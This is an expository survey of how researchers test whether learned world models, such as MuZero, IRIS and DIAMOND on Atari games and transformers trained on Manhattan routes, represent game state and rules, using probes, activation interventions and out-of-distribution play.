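An agent can play well using a model that doesn't predict frames. The best-known example is MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020. One of its networks turns the recent frames into a code. A second takes a code and an action and predicts the next code and the reward. A third estimates, from any code, which actions look promising and how much reward is still to come. Training compares the predicted rewards, estimates and actions with those from real play and from the agent's own search. It doesn't require the codes to reproduce the frames, so they can leave out anything that doesn't affect the score, such as the colour of the background.

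Before each move in the real game, MuZero tries many sequences of actions in its model and follows the promising ones further, much as UCT does with the emulator. It then plays one action and starts again from the next real frame, which limits how far the predictions can drift, as the short rollouts do in SimPLe.

MuZero, trained on only 100,000 steps of real play, had a mean human-normalized score of 0.56, about half that of IRIS. Its successor EfficientZero reached 1.94. EfficientZero added a loss that makes each predicted code resemble the code of the frame that actually came next. Rewards are rare in many games, so with little data they may not be enough to train a model, whereas the next frame provides a target at every step. EfficientZero also made two other changes, so the added loss may not account for the whole improvement. Its own successor, EfficientZero V2, has a mean of 2.43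 in the table of *Mixture-of-World Models*, well above every agent that learns only from imagined play.

Part of that advantage comes from the search, which can greatly improve play but takes more computation, as Micheli and colleagues note. The scores therefore don't show that a model without frames is better. *JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison. Its agent uses diffusion like DIAMOND, but it predicts a code of 1,024 numbers instead of an image of 12,288, and it doesn't search. The agent learns the code by predicting future codes, the reward and the end of the game. In five Atari games, scores fell slightly when the researchers also trained the code to reconstruct the frame. They fell most when the code came from a separate network that had learned only to reconstruct frames. Training took 38 hours per game on one graphics processor, compared with 98 for DIAMOND.

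This agrees with Leibfried and colleagues' 2017 finding that a reward predictor did worse with a code trained only on frames. A code that must reproduce the whole picture uses part of its capacity for things that never affect the score.

The drawback of a model without frames is that its errors are harder to find. When the ball reverses in mid-flight in a Simulus rollout, anyone can see it. The same mistake in MuZero's codes would show up only as a bad move or a wrong reward, neither of which would reveal the ball's predicted position.

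## Looking for the game state inside the network

The codes inside a frame predictor are no easier to interpret than MuZero's, even though the network outputs a picture. To test the fourth claim, that a model encodes the game's state, researchers have to work out what the network's internal numbers represent. They can switch some of them off and see what disappears from the picture, or try to compute a known quantity, such as the ball's position, from them.

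### Switching factors off

Oh and colleagues tried the first method on their own network. In its action layer, each action has its own list of 2,048 multipliers, one for every factor. After training the network on Seaquest, they compared these lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way, −1 when they point opposite ways, and 0 when they are unrelated.

Actions that move the submarine in the same direction, such as "up" and "up and fire", had positive similarities, and actions that move it in opposite directions had negative ones. Each action is input as a row of zeros with a one in a different place, which doesn't indicate which actions are alike, so the network could only have learned this from their effects on the picture.

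The researchers then measured how much each factor's multiplier varies from action to action. They put the most variable factors, about 40% of the total, in one group and the rest in another. They ran the network twice on the same frames and action, setting a different group to zero each time.

With only the high-variance factors, the network drew the submarine sharply in its new position and left everything else at the average pixel values. These averages appear wherever the decoder outputs zero, because the researchers had subtracted them from the training frames. With only the low-variance factors, the other objects moved and the oxygen gauge changed, but the submarine stayed where it had been.

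The network had therefore separated what the player controls from what moves by itself, although it was trained only to predict the next frame. Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the groups, because factors that hardly vary with the action can hardly make the submarine respond to it. The high-variance factors are more informative because they did not draw the fish, although they could have.

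The separation is incomplete. The low-variance factors still drew the submarine in its old place, so both groups must contain some information about its position. The method also finds only what responds to the joystick. In Pong, it might find the paddle, but the ball's position would be among the remaining factors.

### Reading a quantity with a probe

A probe is a small predictor trained to compute a known quantity from the internal activity of a network whose weights no longer change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that restricting probes to simple functions avoids trivial results. A large enough probe could find the ball in the raw pixels by itself, and its success would then say nothing about the network under study. Most probes are therefore linear:

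ŷ = w1 h1 + w2 h2 + … + wn hn + b

The h values are the network's activations, and ŷ is the probe's estimate of a quantity such as the ball's horizontal position. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b.

Training the probe also requires the true positions, which can be read from the Atari console's memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated copies of the games' code to find which byte of memory holds which quantity. They identified 308 quantities in 22 games, including scores, remaining lives, and the positions of players and enemies. Their software outputs these values as labels for every frame.

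They used the labels to compare several ways of training an encoder. One was next-frame prediction, using a network modelled on the 2015 baseline that doesn't receive the action. Each encoder produced 256 numbers, from which a linear probe for each quantity predicted which of the 256 possible byte values it had. The F1 score in the table, which is 1 for a perfect probe, combines how often a probe detects a value when it occurs with how often its predictions of that value are correct.

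| Quantity | Commonest value every time | Untrained network | Frame predictor | Encoder trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of small objects | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Position of the player's object | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Position of other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Mean over 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

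The untrained network reached three-quarters of the frame predictor's mean score. Its random weights scramble the picture but don't erase it, and a probe can learn to undo some of the scrambling. A probe's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the same probe's score on an untrained network.

The frame predictor did worst on small objects, which Anand and colleagues attribute to the fact that missing a few pixels adds little to the training loss. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, found something similar in an artificial environment. A model trained to predict the next token left out a quantity it could have computed from its input, but using that quantity would have lowered its loss by only about 0.3%. When the model also had to predict the quantity directly, it became readable inside the network, though not in every training run.

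F1 treats a near miss like a wild guess. For positions, R² is more natural:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value and ȳ its average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that always gives the average has 0, and a worse one has a negative value. High values can sound better than they are. If a ball is equally likely to be anywhere across a screen 160 pixels wide, its position has a standard deviation of 46 pixels. An R² of 0.85 then leaves a typical error of 46 × √0.15, or 18 pixels, and an R² of 0.97 leaves 8.

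### The ball in Breakout and Pong

Zhang (2026), in the short paper *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed IRIS and DIAMOND. Zhang recorded the activity of every layer for 10,000 frames per game and trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe for each quantity, using labels from the console's memory. Zhang tested the probes with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives R² in Breakout for each model's best layer and for the controls.

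| Source of the numbers | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
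| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

In Pong, R² for the ball's position was at least 0.95 in both models. The best linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has no bricks and fewer objects.

A linear probe reads the paddle and the score equally well from the raw pixels, so their near-perfect values are not evidence about the world models, and only the values for the ball can be.

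A linear function can find the ball in the raw pixels, so the raw-pixel probe probably failed on the ball for lack of data. Below the bricks, where the background is black, multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number and adding up the results gives the ball's column times its total brightness. To learn such weights, each probe had 8,000 frames, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. The scores of about −0.5 with shuffled labels also suggest overfitting, since a probe that found nothing and didn't overfit would score close to zero. Zhang takes the failure as a sign that the models extract structure that isn't directly available in the pixels, but the comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that a probe can learn to read the ball from the models' codes with much less data than it would need for the pixels.

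The untrained control has an R² of −1.14 for the paddle. This is puzzling because the paddle is easy to read from the pixels, and the untrained network of Anand and colleagues kept much of the state in Breakout (an F1 of 0.51, against 0.17 for guessing). Zhang doesn't describe the control in enough detail to explain the difference. Zhang also reports the variation between the five rotations but not between separately trained copies of each model.

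The more serious difficulty for IRIS is that most of the information about the ball's position is already in the image encoder, which only has to compress a frame so that it can be redrawn. The probe scores 0.83 on the encoder and between 0.84 and 0.85 on every layer of the transformer, so the part of the model that learned to predict what happens next adds only about 0.02. Zhang suggests that the encoder handles where things are and the transformer handles how they change. That may be right, but a probe that reads positions from single frames can't confirm it.

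DIAMOND has no separate encoder of this kind. In its early layers, the linear probe did worse than guessing the average, with an R² as low as −1.45. Its R² peaked at 0.81 in the narrow middle of the network, then fell again. In one of the later layers, the linear probe had an R² of −0.27 while the nonlinear one had 0.91, so the position was still there in a form the linear probe couldn't use. The low values for the ball's height may have a similar cause. Both models can draw the ball, so they must represent its height in some form, and 0.58 is better read as a lower limit on the height information in the codes than as a measure of it.

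### Pushing the internal state

A probe may be able to read a quantity from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it to make the prediction. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can reach a high R² even when the quantity accounts for only a small share of the variation in that activity. One can test whether the network uses the quantity by changing its value inside the network and checking whether the output changes.

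Zhang did this in the middle of IRIS's transformer, at layer 5, in Breakout. With w for the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, the intervention is

h′ = h + α w

so a larger α makes the probe read, for example, a paddle further to one side. Zhang measured how far the probabilities of the next tokens moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero if the old probabilities p and the new ones q are identical. The correlation between the size of the push and the KL divergence was 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and that they don't merely accompany its predictions.

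The correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion. KL divergence is zero without a push and never negative, so its curve is flat at zero and grows roughly with α² for modest pushes. This holds for any direction that affects the output. If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is 0.97, so a random direction could produce the same figure. Zhang reports no pushes in random directions, and doesn't report whether the ball or the paddle in the predicted frame moved as intended.

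The sizes of the effects are more informative than the correlations. At α = 40, a push along the paddle's direction gave a divergence of 0.033, about the same as a change from even odds to 63:37. An equally long push along the ball's direction gave 0.002, which corresponds to a change from even odds to 53:47. IRIS's predictions therefore respond more to the paddle's direction than to the ball's. It is still unknown whether the ball's direction matters more than a random one.

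Zhang also replaced whole tokens. Replacing the token that covers the score and some of the bricks gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. The results were similar whether the replacement was zero, an average or a random token. This is stronger evidence that the model depends on that part of the picture, although the token also comes first in each frame, and its position may contribute to the effect.

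Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, show how comparison with a random push can change the conclusion of an experiment. Their network has 192 internal numbers and predicts the motion of two colliding balls from noisy coordinates, not pixels. They changed the internal numbers once (the push), let the network run for 12 steps, and compared the result with a simulation in which the ball actually had the new velocity or position. Velocity pushes restricted to four directions passed all their criteria in two of three newly trained networks, while random pushes of the same size passed in none. For changes of position, the intended push, a random push and no push at all each met the basic accuracy test in all three networks tested, presumably because the shifts were small. Without the last two as controls, the intended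 push would have appeared to work in every network.

Failure is ambiguous too, because pushing the activations along one direction may not be enough to change what the model represents. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed the video encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 on videos of a moving ball. A probe could read the ball's speed from the early layers, but its direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. The direction of motion occupied dozens of dimensions, and changing it took a coordinated push in all of them. These encoders receive no actions, and it isn't known whether IRIS stores motion in the same way. If it does, a push along one direction could barely move the predicted ball even though the model uses the ball's direction of motion.

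### The comparison with Othello

Zhang's study follows a line of work on the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) recounts that nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from the network's activity, while the same probes failed on an untrained network. Linear probes also worked once researchers described the board in a suitable way. When researchers edited the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board.

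The Othello evidence is stronger than the Atari results, though Zhang describes them as parallel. A Breakout frame shows the ball, but a list of Othello moves doesn't show who owns which square after a dozen flips, so the network has to compute it. The Othello edits also had a right answer, so an edit that made the network predict different but illegal moves would have counted against the claim. In Zhang's test, any change counts in favour.

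*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) applies the stricter standard to models that solve Rubik's cubes. The researchers used probes to replace the model's internal representation of the cube with that of a different cube, and counted an edit as successful only if the model's next move was good for the new cube. The equivalent in Breakout would be to change the code until the probe reads the ball as ten pixels further left, then measure where the model draws it.

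### Having the state and having the rules

Even if a probe could read every quantity in Pong perfectly from the network's activations, and every change to those activations moved the right object, the model could still predict the ball's position in the next frame wrongly.

Part of the problem is the choice of labels. Anand and colleagues list six for Pong, covering the two paddles, the ball's two coordinates and the two scores. None describes motion, but a model needs the ball's velocity as well as its position to predict the next frame. Anyone with the labels could calculate velocity by subtracting successive positions, then probe for it.

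Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, probed for positions and velocities in three simple control tasks, including CartPole, where a moving cart swings up and balances a pole. They tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, which is trained without reconstructing frames. The probes' errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of the error with shuffled labels for positions, and between 3 and 22% for velocities. Models trained on images had clearly larger velocity errors than models that received the true state.

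The same paper gives an exact condition for having the rules as well as the state. Write r(s) for the code of state s, F for the game's own transition and G for the learned one. For every state and action,

G(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a))

Encoding a state s as r(s) and then applying the learned transition G must give the same code as letting the game take the step and encoding the result. For the model to keep the whole state, different states must also have different codes. A probe on real frames examines only the codes r(s), so it does not test G.

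To demonstrate this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider built a CartPole model that used the true state as its code and the real simulator plus random noise as its transition. As they increased the noise, the planner using the model earned less reward, while the probes' R² stayed at exactly 1. They therefore propose running the model forward on recorded actions and comparing its predicted code with the code of the real frame at each step. This test showed that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their rollouts were inaccurate. In CartPole, the predictions of all three image-trained models diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds.

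A model can also fail specifically at predicting the effects of actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested three trained copies of LeWorldModel on Cheetah, the running robot. A probe could read the robot's current speed moderately well, with an R² of 0.58 to 0.61. Vakalis then applied different actions from the same starting point and compared the predicted and actual effects on speed after five steps. The predicted effects had an R² between −6.33 and −3.36, much worse than predicting no effect.

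The predicted change in the whole code pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that the speed probe reads was almost unrelated to the real effect and about twice as large. A measure that compares whole codes would have missed this error, just as squared error over a whole frame misses the ball. Another model, PreJEPA, did not fail in this way and did about as well as predicting no effect.

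None of these tasks is an Atari game, and the size of the errors may not carry over. The closest Atari comparison comes from two studies of DIAMOND in Pong. Zhang's linear probe read the ball's position with an R² of up to 0.98, but the paddle vanished from a rollout when Lu and colleagues connected a frozen copy of the model to an unfamiliar player. The two studies may have used different trained copies. One could make both measurements on the same copy by giving the model and the emulator the same actions, reading the ball's position from the predicted code after every step, and comparing it with the byte in the console's memory.

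## Checking whether the model learned the rules or its training player's habits

Lu and colleagues connected DIAMOND's model of Pong to an unfamiliar player, and the paddle vanished. Only the player's choices had changed, so a model that had learned the game's rules should still have predicted the frames correctly.

A low error on one player's games doesn't show that the model learned the rules rather than the player's habits. The recordings contain only the situations this player got into and the moves it made there. Many different models can make the same predictions for those games but different predictions for other games. These models all have the same training loss, whether or not they follow the rules.

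### A predictor that ignores the joystick

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe an extreme case. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that frame s′ follows the recent frames s and the action a, and π(a | s) for the probability that the training player chooses a. Averaged over the player's choices, s′ follows s with probability

Tπ(s′ | s) = Σa T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

A degenerate model predicts this average whatever action it receives:

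T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ Tπ(s′ | s)

The degenerate model in effect predicts the training player's next move. If that player always makes the same move in the same situation, only one term of the sum remains, and the model's predictions are exactly right on every recorded game.

Pong has six joystick actions, but they move the paddle in only three ways: up, down or not at all. In the 2015 recordings, 30% of actions were random. A third of those would have the same effect as the DQN's preferred move, so the paddle would depart from that move on only 20% of steps. A model that ignores the joystick but has learned the DQN's preferences predicts the paddle's movement correctly on the other 80%, or on 87% with 20% random actions, as in 2017. The model can learn these preferences because the DQN chose its moves from recent frames like those the model receives.

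A long rollout might not expose this model either. After a random move, the DQN brings its paddle back to the ball. The model also draws the paddle near the ball, so the predicted and real frames soon match again. The fault becomes obvious with a different player. If that player leaves the paddle still while the ball goes past, the model draws the paddle following the ball. If the player moves at random, the model predicts the paddle correctly on only a third of steps.

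Oh and colleagues' baseline network received no action as input, so it could predict the player's moves only from the player's habits in the training data. Its squared error was close to the full network's except in Seaquest.

Nam and colleagues looked for the same fault in simpler environments than Atari. In one of them, Push-T, an expert program pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. When the expert is far from the block, the recordings mostly show it moving towards the block. In a variant called Avoid-T, the task is to steer around the block. Every position and movement in Avoid-T is familiar from Push-T, but many combinations of the two are new. A model trained on Push-T did poorly at planning in Avoid-T.

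To measure whether models respond to the action, the researchers kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action a with other actions a′, and computed

S(s) = average over a′ of ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖

where φ is the representation the model computes from the state and the action. A model that ignores the action has S = 0. In all four base environments, S was lower in the regions where the expert's goal left it little choice of movement. This fits the degenerate case, but a low S isn't always a fault. A Pong paddle at the top of the screen doesn't respond to "up" either.

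The failures can't all come from models ignoring the action. When the researchers gave models the true positions instead of images, planning worked as well in Avoid-T and the other tasks without contact as in the original tasks, or better, so at least part of the trouble in those tasks must come from how the models encode images. In tasks where the program has to touch and move objects, planning got worse even with the true positions, and prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand.

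### One frame, several actions

The simplest check on a frame predictor is to start from one frame and compare its predictions for different actions. Oh and colleagues published such predictions for Seaquest, among other examples. Readers can see whether the submarine responds correctly to each action, but a few examples can't show how often it does.

Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, use a measure of controllability that comes from the work on Genie. It builds on the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common score for image quality:

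PSNR = 10 · log10(M² / E)

where M is the largest possible pixel value and E is the mean squared error. The researchers predict the frame four steps ahead twice, once with the recorded actions and once with random ones, and compare both predictions with the real frame. The difference between the two scores is

ΔPSNR = 10 · log10(E_random / E_recorded)

A model that ignores the joystick predicts the same frame from random actions as from the recorded ones, so it scores zero. The researchers' model of 50 platform games, trained on random play, scored 0.45, meaning that random actions raised its squared error by about 11%.

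ΔPSNR depends on a ratio of errors, so it also rises when the model gets better at drawing the background. If the error is 9 with the recorded actions and a wrong action adds 1, ΔPSNR is 0.46. If a better background cuts the error with the recorded actions to 4.5 and a wrong action still adds 1, ΔPSNR rises to 0.87, even though the model responds to actions no better. On Atari, one can avoid this problem by comparing the position of the player's object in each predicted frame with its position in the emulator after the same action.

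### People at the controls

Chiappa and colleagues had people play Breakout, Freeway and Pong inside their 2017 models. They chose these games because the actions are simple. They didn't expect a model to handle structured sequences of moves that the DQN never made, such as walking up and down the alley in Bowling.

In the Pong session the researchers show, a person played for 500 steps (33 seconds). The opponent scored five times and the person twice, and the model updated the score correctly. The score was also correct in a 350-step Breakout session, and the researchers judged the movement in both games to be accurate. Someone who loses five points out of seven plays quite differently from a well-trained DQN, so the Pong session is evidence for the second of the five claims, that the model predicts well under other actions. But there is only one session per game, and a person watching the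 screen may not notice a ball that bounces at a slightly wrong angle. Replaying the person's joystick moves in the emulator would show where the predicted game diverges from the real one.

People could play for longer in models trained on a mixture of real and predicted frames than in models trained only on predicted frames, which broke down more easily in situations that the recordings didn't contain. Yet training only on predicted frames had given the lowest error over long rollouts of recorded play. Chiappa and colleagues suggest that models with better long-term test accuracy are more likely to overfit to the training player. Someone who chose among these models by their error at step 100 could therefore have picked the worst one for a new player.

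People also drove in the racing simulator for several hundred frames, and the model handled collisions with the wall on the right side of the track. In the mazes, a player who turned in a full circle found the same walls again, but in one case a player walked through a wall with a painting on it. Paintings were rare in the recordings. The model had learned that plain walls are solid but did not generalize this to a wall that looked different.

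### Actions as false causes

Chiappa and colleagues also report that their models sometimes predicted an event from a sequence of actions that had always accompanied it in the recordings, rather than from its real cause.

This may partly explain why the models with the best test results were so fragile. The DQN chose its actions from the real frames, so the recorded actions contain information about what was on the screen. If the DQN keeps pressing "up", the ball is probably high. A model whose predicted ball has blurred could infer the ball's position from the actions, and training on long stretches of predicted frames would reinforce this. The error on recorded games would fall. But a person playing in the model sees only the predicted frames, so their moves contain no new information about the ball. If they move the paddle up for no reason, the ball might drift up too.

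This is only a possible explanation, but it is easy to test in Pong by giving the model different joystick moves from the same frames while the ball is in mid-flight. The real ball doesn't respond to the joystick before it reaches the paddle, so any change in the predicted ball's path up to that point is an error. DIAMOND's motorway model had a similar fault when it predicted that braking would make the traffic ahead stop.

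A high S or ΔPSNR would not reveal this kind of error and might hide it, because a ball that wrongly follows the joystick makes the prediction more sensitive to the action.

### Changing the game

*HackAtari* (2024) offers altered versions of Atari games, some with different colours and others with different gameplay, such as a ball that drifts slightly. The alterations test whether game-playing agents are robust and can adapt.

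A drifting ball would be an unfair test of a trained frame predictor. The recordings contain no drift, so even a model that had learned the original rules perfectly would predict the wrong path. A test of the fifth claim, that the model has learned the rules, should keep the rules and change the situation, for example by moving the ball in the emulator's saved state. One can then compare the model's error from the edited state with its error from ordinary starting positions. The edits need care, because a changed byte may contradict another and produce a state that the game could never reach.

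Changes of appearance are harder to interpret. A model that fails with a green ball might still have the right rules for a white one, since its first layer has only ever responded to white balls. *Learning Shared Dynamics with Meta-World Models* (2018) tests whether a model can capture the motion shared by five variants of Pong that look different. It describes training with and without matching frames from the different variants. Learning across several known appearances, as this test requires, is easier than handling an unfamiliar one.

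### Accurate routes and an incoherent map

Work outside Atari has gone further in testing accurate predictors in new situations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed the start, the destination and the compass directions between them, and the transformers predicted the next direction. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns.

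They use a variant of Connect-4 to show that this figure is less impressive than it sounds. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of one in seven is wrong only when a column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are legal from there. Their compression score measures how well a model's output reflects this, with 1 being the best. They also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. The last three columns give the share of completed routes that were legal throughout.

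| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression score | No detours | Detours at 10% of turns | Detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

A driver who always takes the shortest path is like a DQN that never makes random moves. Models trained on such drivers' routes planned excellent routes, but a few forced turns ruined almost every one. In Othello, a model trained on championship games likewise failed as soon as detours forced it into unusual moves, while a model trained on synthetic games still played almost perfectly.

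Even the random-walk model seemed to have a poor map. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its routes, they found streets that ran in impossible directions or would have to pass above others. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors could not explain the model's map.

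Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this reading after studying the inside of the random-walk model. From its internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the taxi's internal position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the right final turn from the new position in at least one case. (One case is a low bar.)

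Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to the model losing track of its location, even though its map is good. In the routes used to reconstruct the map, start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long route and far from the destination, the model's internal signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signals for other intersections interfere with it. The model may then predict a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of the illegal turns. In 94 of the route pairs they examined, the model failed the compression test even though its activity showed the correct intersection for both routes.

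A wrong prediction in an unusual situation therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the rules. If a Pong model sends the ball off at the wrong angle, it may have the wrong rule for bounces, or it may have the right rule and have misplaced the ball. The result is the same for someone practising in the model, but the difference matters to someone trying to repair it. The random-walk model was also the best of the three, so its good map doesn't show that the models trained on shortest paths had one.

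### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

A model may also predict motion accurately without having learned the laws behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions well, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet, but its force predictions were poor. When they searched for a formula that fitted these predictions, they got a different, meaningless law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

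Their general method is to train copies of a model on many small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state. Suppose each position in a board game is randomly labelled 0 or 1, and each copy is trained on a few of these examples. If the original model has learned to represent positions, its copies should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers for lists that lead to different positions. Models of Othello tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when their discs were in different places.

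For next-move prediction, that grouping is reasonable, because the boards have the same legal answers. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the taxi model and argue that it helps, because if the model confuses two intersections with the same legal turns, its next turn is still legal. The orbit result can also be reasonable for the model's original task, since Kepler could predict the planets' paths from ellipses, without Newton's laws of motion and gravity. But such a model would be of little use if the sun's mass changed. A frame predictor that has learned the usual paths of the ball in Pong could likewise be of little use when the ball starts from an unusual place.

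### Questions about the whole environment

Recorded play can't answer every question about an environment. For example, whether a player could ever reach a certain place may depend on moves that nobody made. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built around such questions, with 43 small grid worlds, some of which resemble Atari games. A learner first explores a world freely, without rewards, and can reset it at any time. It then has to fill in a hidden part of a frame, notice when a rule has changed, or reach a given arrangement. Each world has all three tasks, which makes 129 problems.

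An altered game works well for testing whether the learner notices a changed rule. The learner has to identify the first step at which the old rules no longer hold, and it isn't penalised for predicting by those rules.

The researchers compared 517 people with five language models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on all three types of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, since the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. Newer models may do much better. None of the five models is a frame predictor, so the scores themselves provide little evidence about the Atari networks.

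When people explored, resets made up about 12.5% of their distinct actions, and after a reset they tended to repeat much of what they had done before. The language models reset far less often. Repeating a sequence with one change lets a learner separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it, but a recording of a DQN playing contains such comparisons only by accident.

### How far wider data helps

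Results from the taxi models support training on more varied play. The random-walk model had more data than the others, but that alone doesn't explain its advantage. The model trained on varied street lengths was larger than the shortest-path model and had over ten times as many routes, yet it handled detours no better. The drivers in its training data still headed straight for their destinations.

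Random play varies less in a video game, because a random player starts every game on the first screen and rarely gets far, whereas a random walk can start anywhere in Manhattan. So Savov and colleagues built an exploring agent that earns its reward by finding situations in which the world model is uncertain. They trained their 50-game model further on 10,000 sessions from either the random player or the exploring agent, then tested both versions on play by an agent that had learned to score well.

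| Game | PSNR, random player | PSNR, exploring agent | ΔPSNR, random player | ΔPSNR, exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.8 | 33.6 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 34.9 | 37.8 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Smurfs | 22.2 | 29.5 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

In Smurfs, random actions raised the error by about 17% after training on random play and by about 61% after training on exploration. In Super Mario Bros., the figures were 14% and 19%. These numbers probably overstate the gain in control. The overall error in Smurfs fell by about four-fifths, as expected once the model had seen the later scenery, and in all three games the fall in overall error was large enough to account for the whole rise in ΔPSNR. Better evidence comes from a study in which people watched 60 clips of Adventure Island II that began with the character in mid-air and judged which model carried out the action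 more accurately. They preferred the model trained on exploration, with an average rating of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Skilled play can also be better training data than random play. In CoinRun, another platform game, ΔPSNR was 0.70 for a model trained on a random player's sessions and 1.89 for one trained on a skilled player's. But a skilled player also played the test games, so this result mainly supports the first claim, that the model is accurate under the training player's policy.

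Random players try every action but reach only a few parts of the game. Skilled players get much more varied positions, though they try few of the possible actions in each. On Atari, one can fill in the missing actions by saving the emulator's state at many points in a skilled player's game and trying other moves from each. Trying every sequence of moves is still impossible, since even ten steps of Pong (two-thirds of a second), with three possible paddle moves per step, allow 3^10 = 59,049 sequences from a single starting frame.

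Nam and colleagues argue that a model doesn't need training data for every combination if each part of the next state depends on only a few things. In Pong, the paddle's next position depends on its current position and the joystick, while the next position of a ball in flight depends only on the ball's own position and motion. If a model learned these as separate rules, recordings that cover each one would be enough, even if a particular arrangement of ball and paddle never occurred. But training on recordings doesn't guarantee that a model learns the rules separately. And when the ball hits the paddle, its path depends on both objects, so the recordings would have to cover many more combinations. Nam and colleagues' models failed on contact between objects even when given the true positions.
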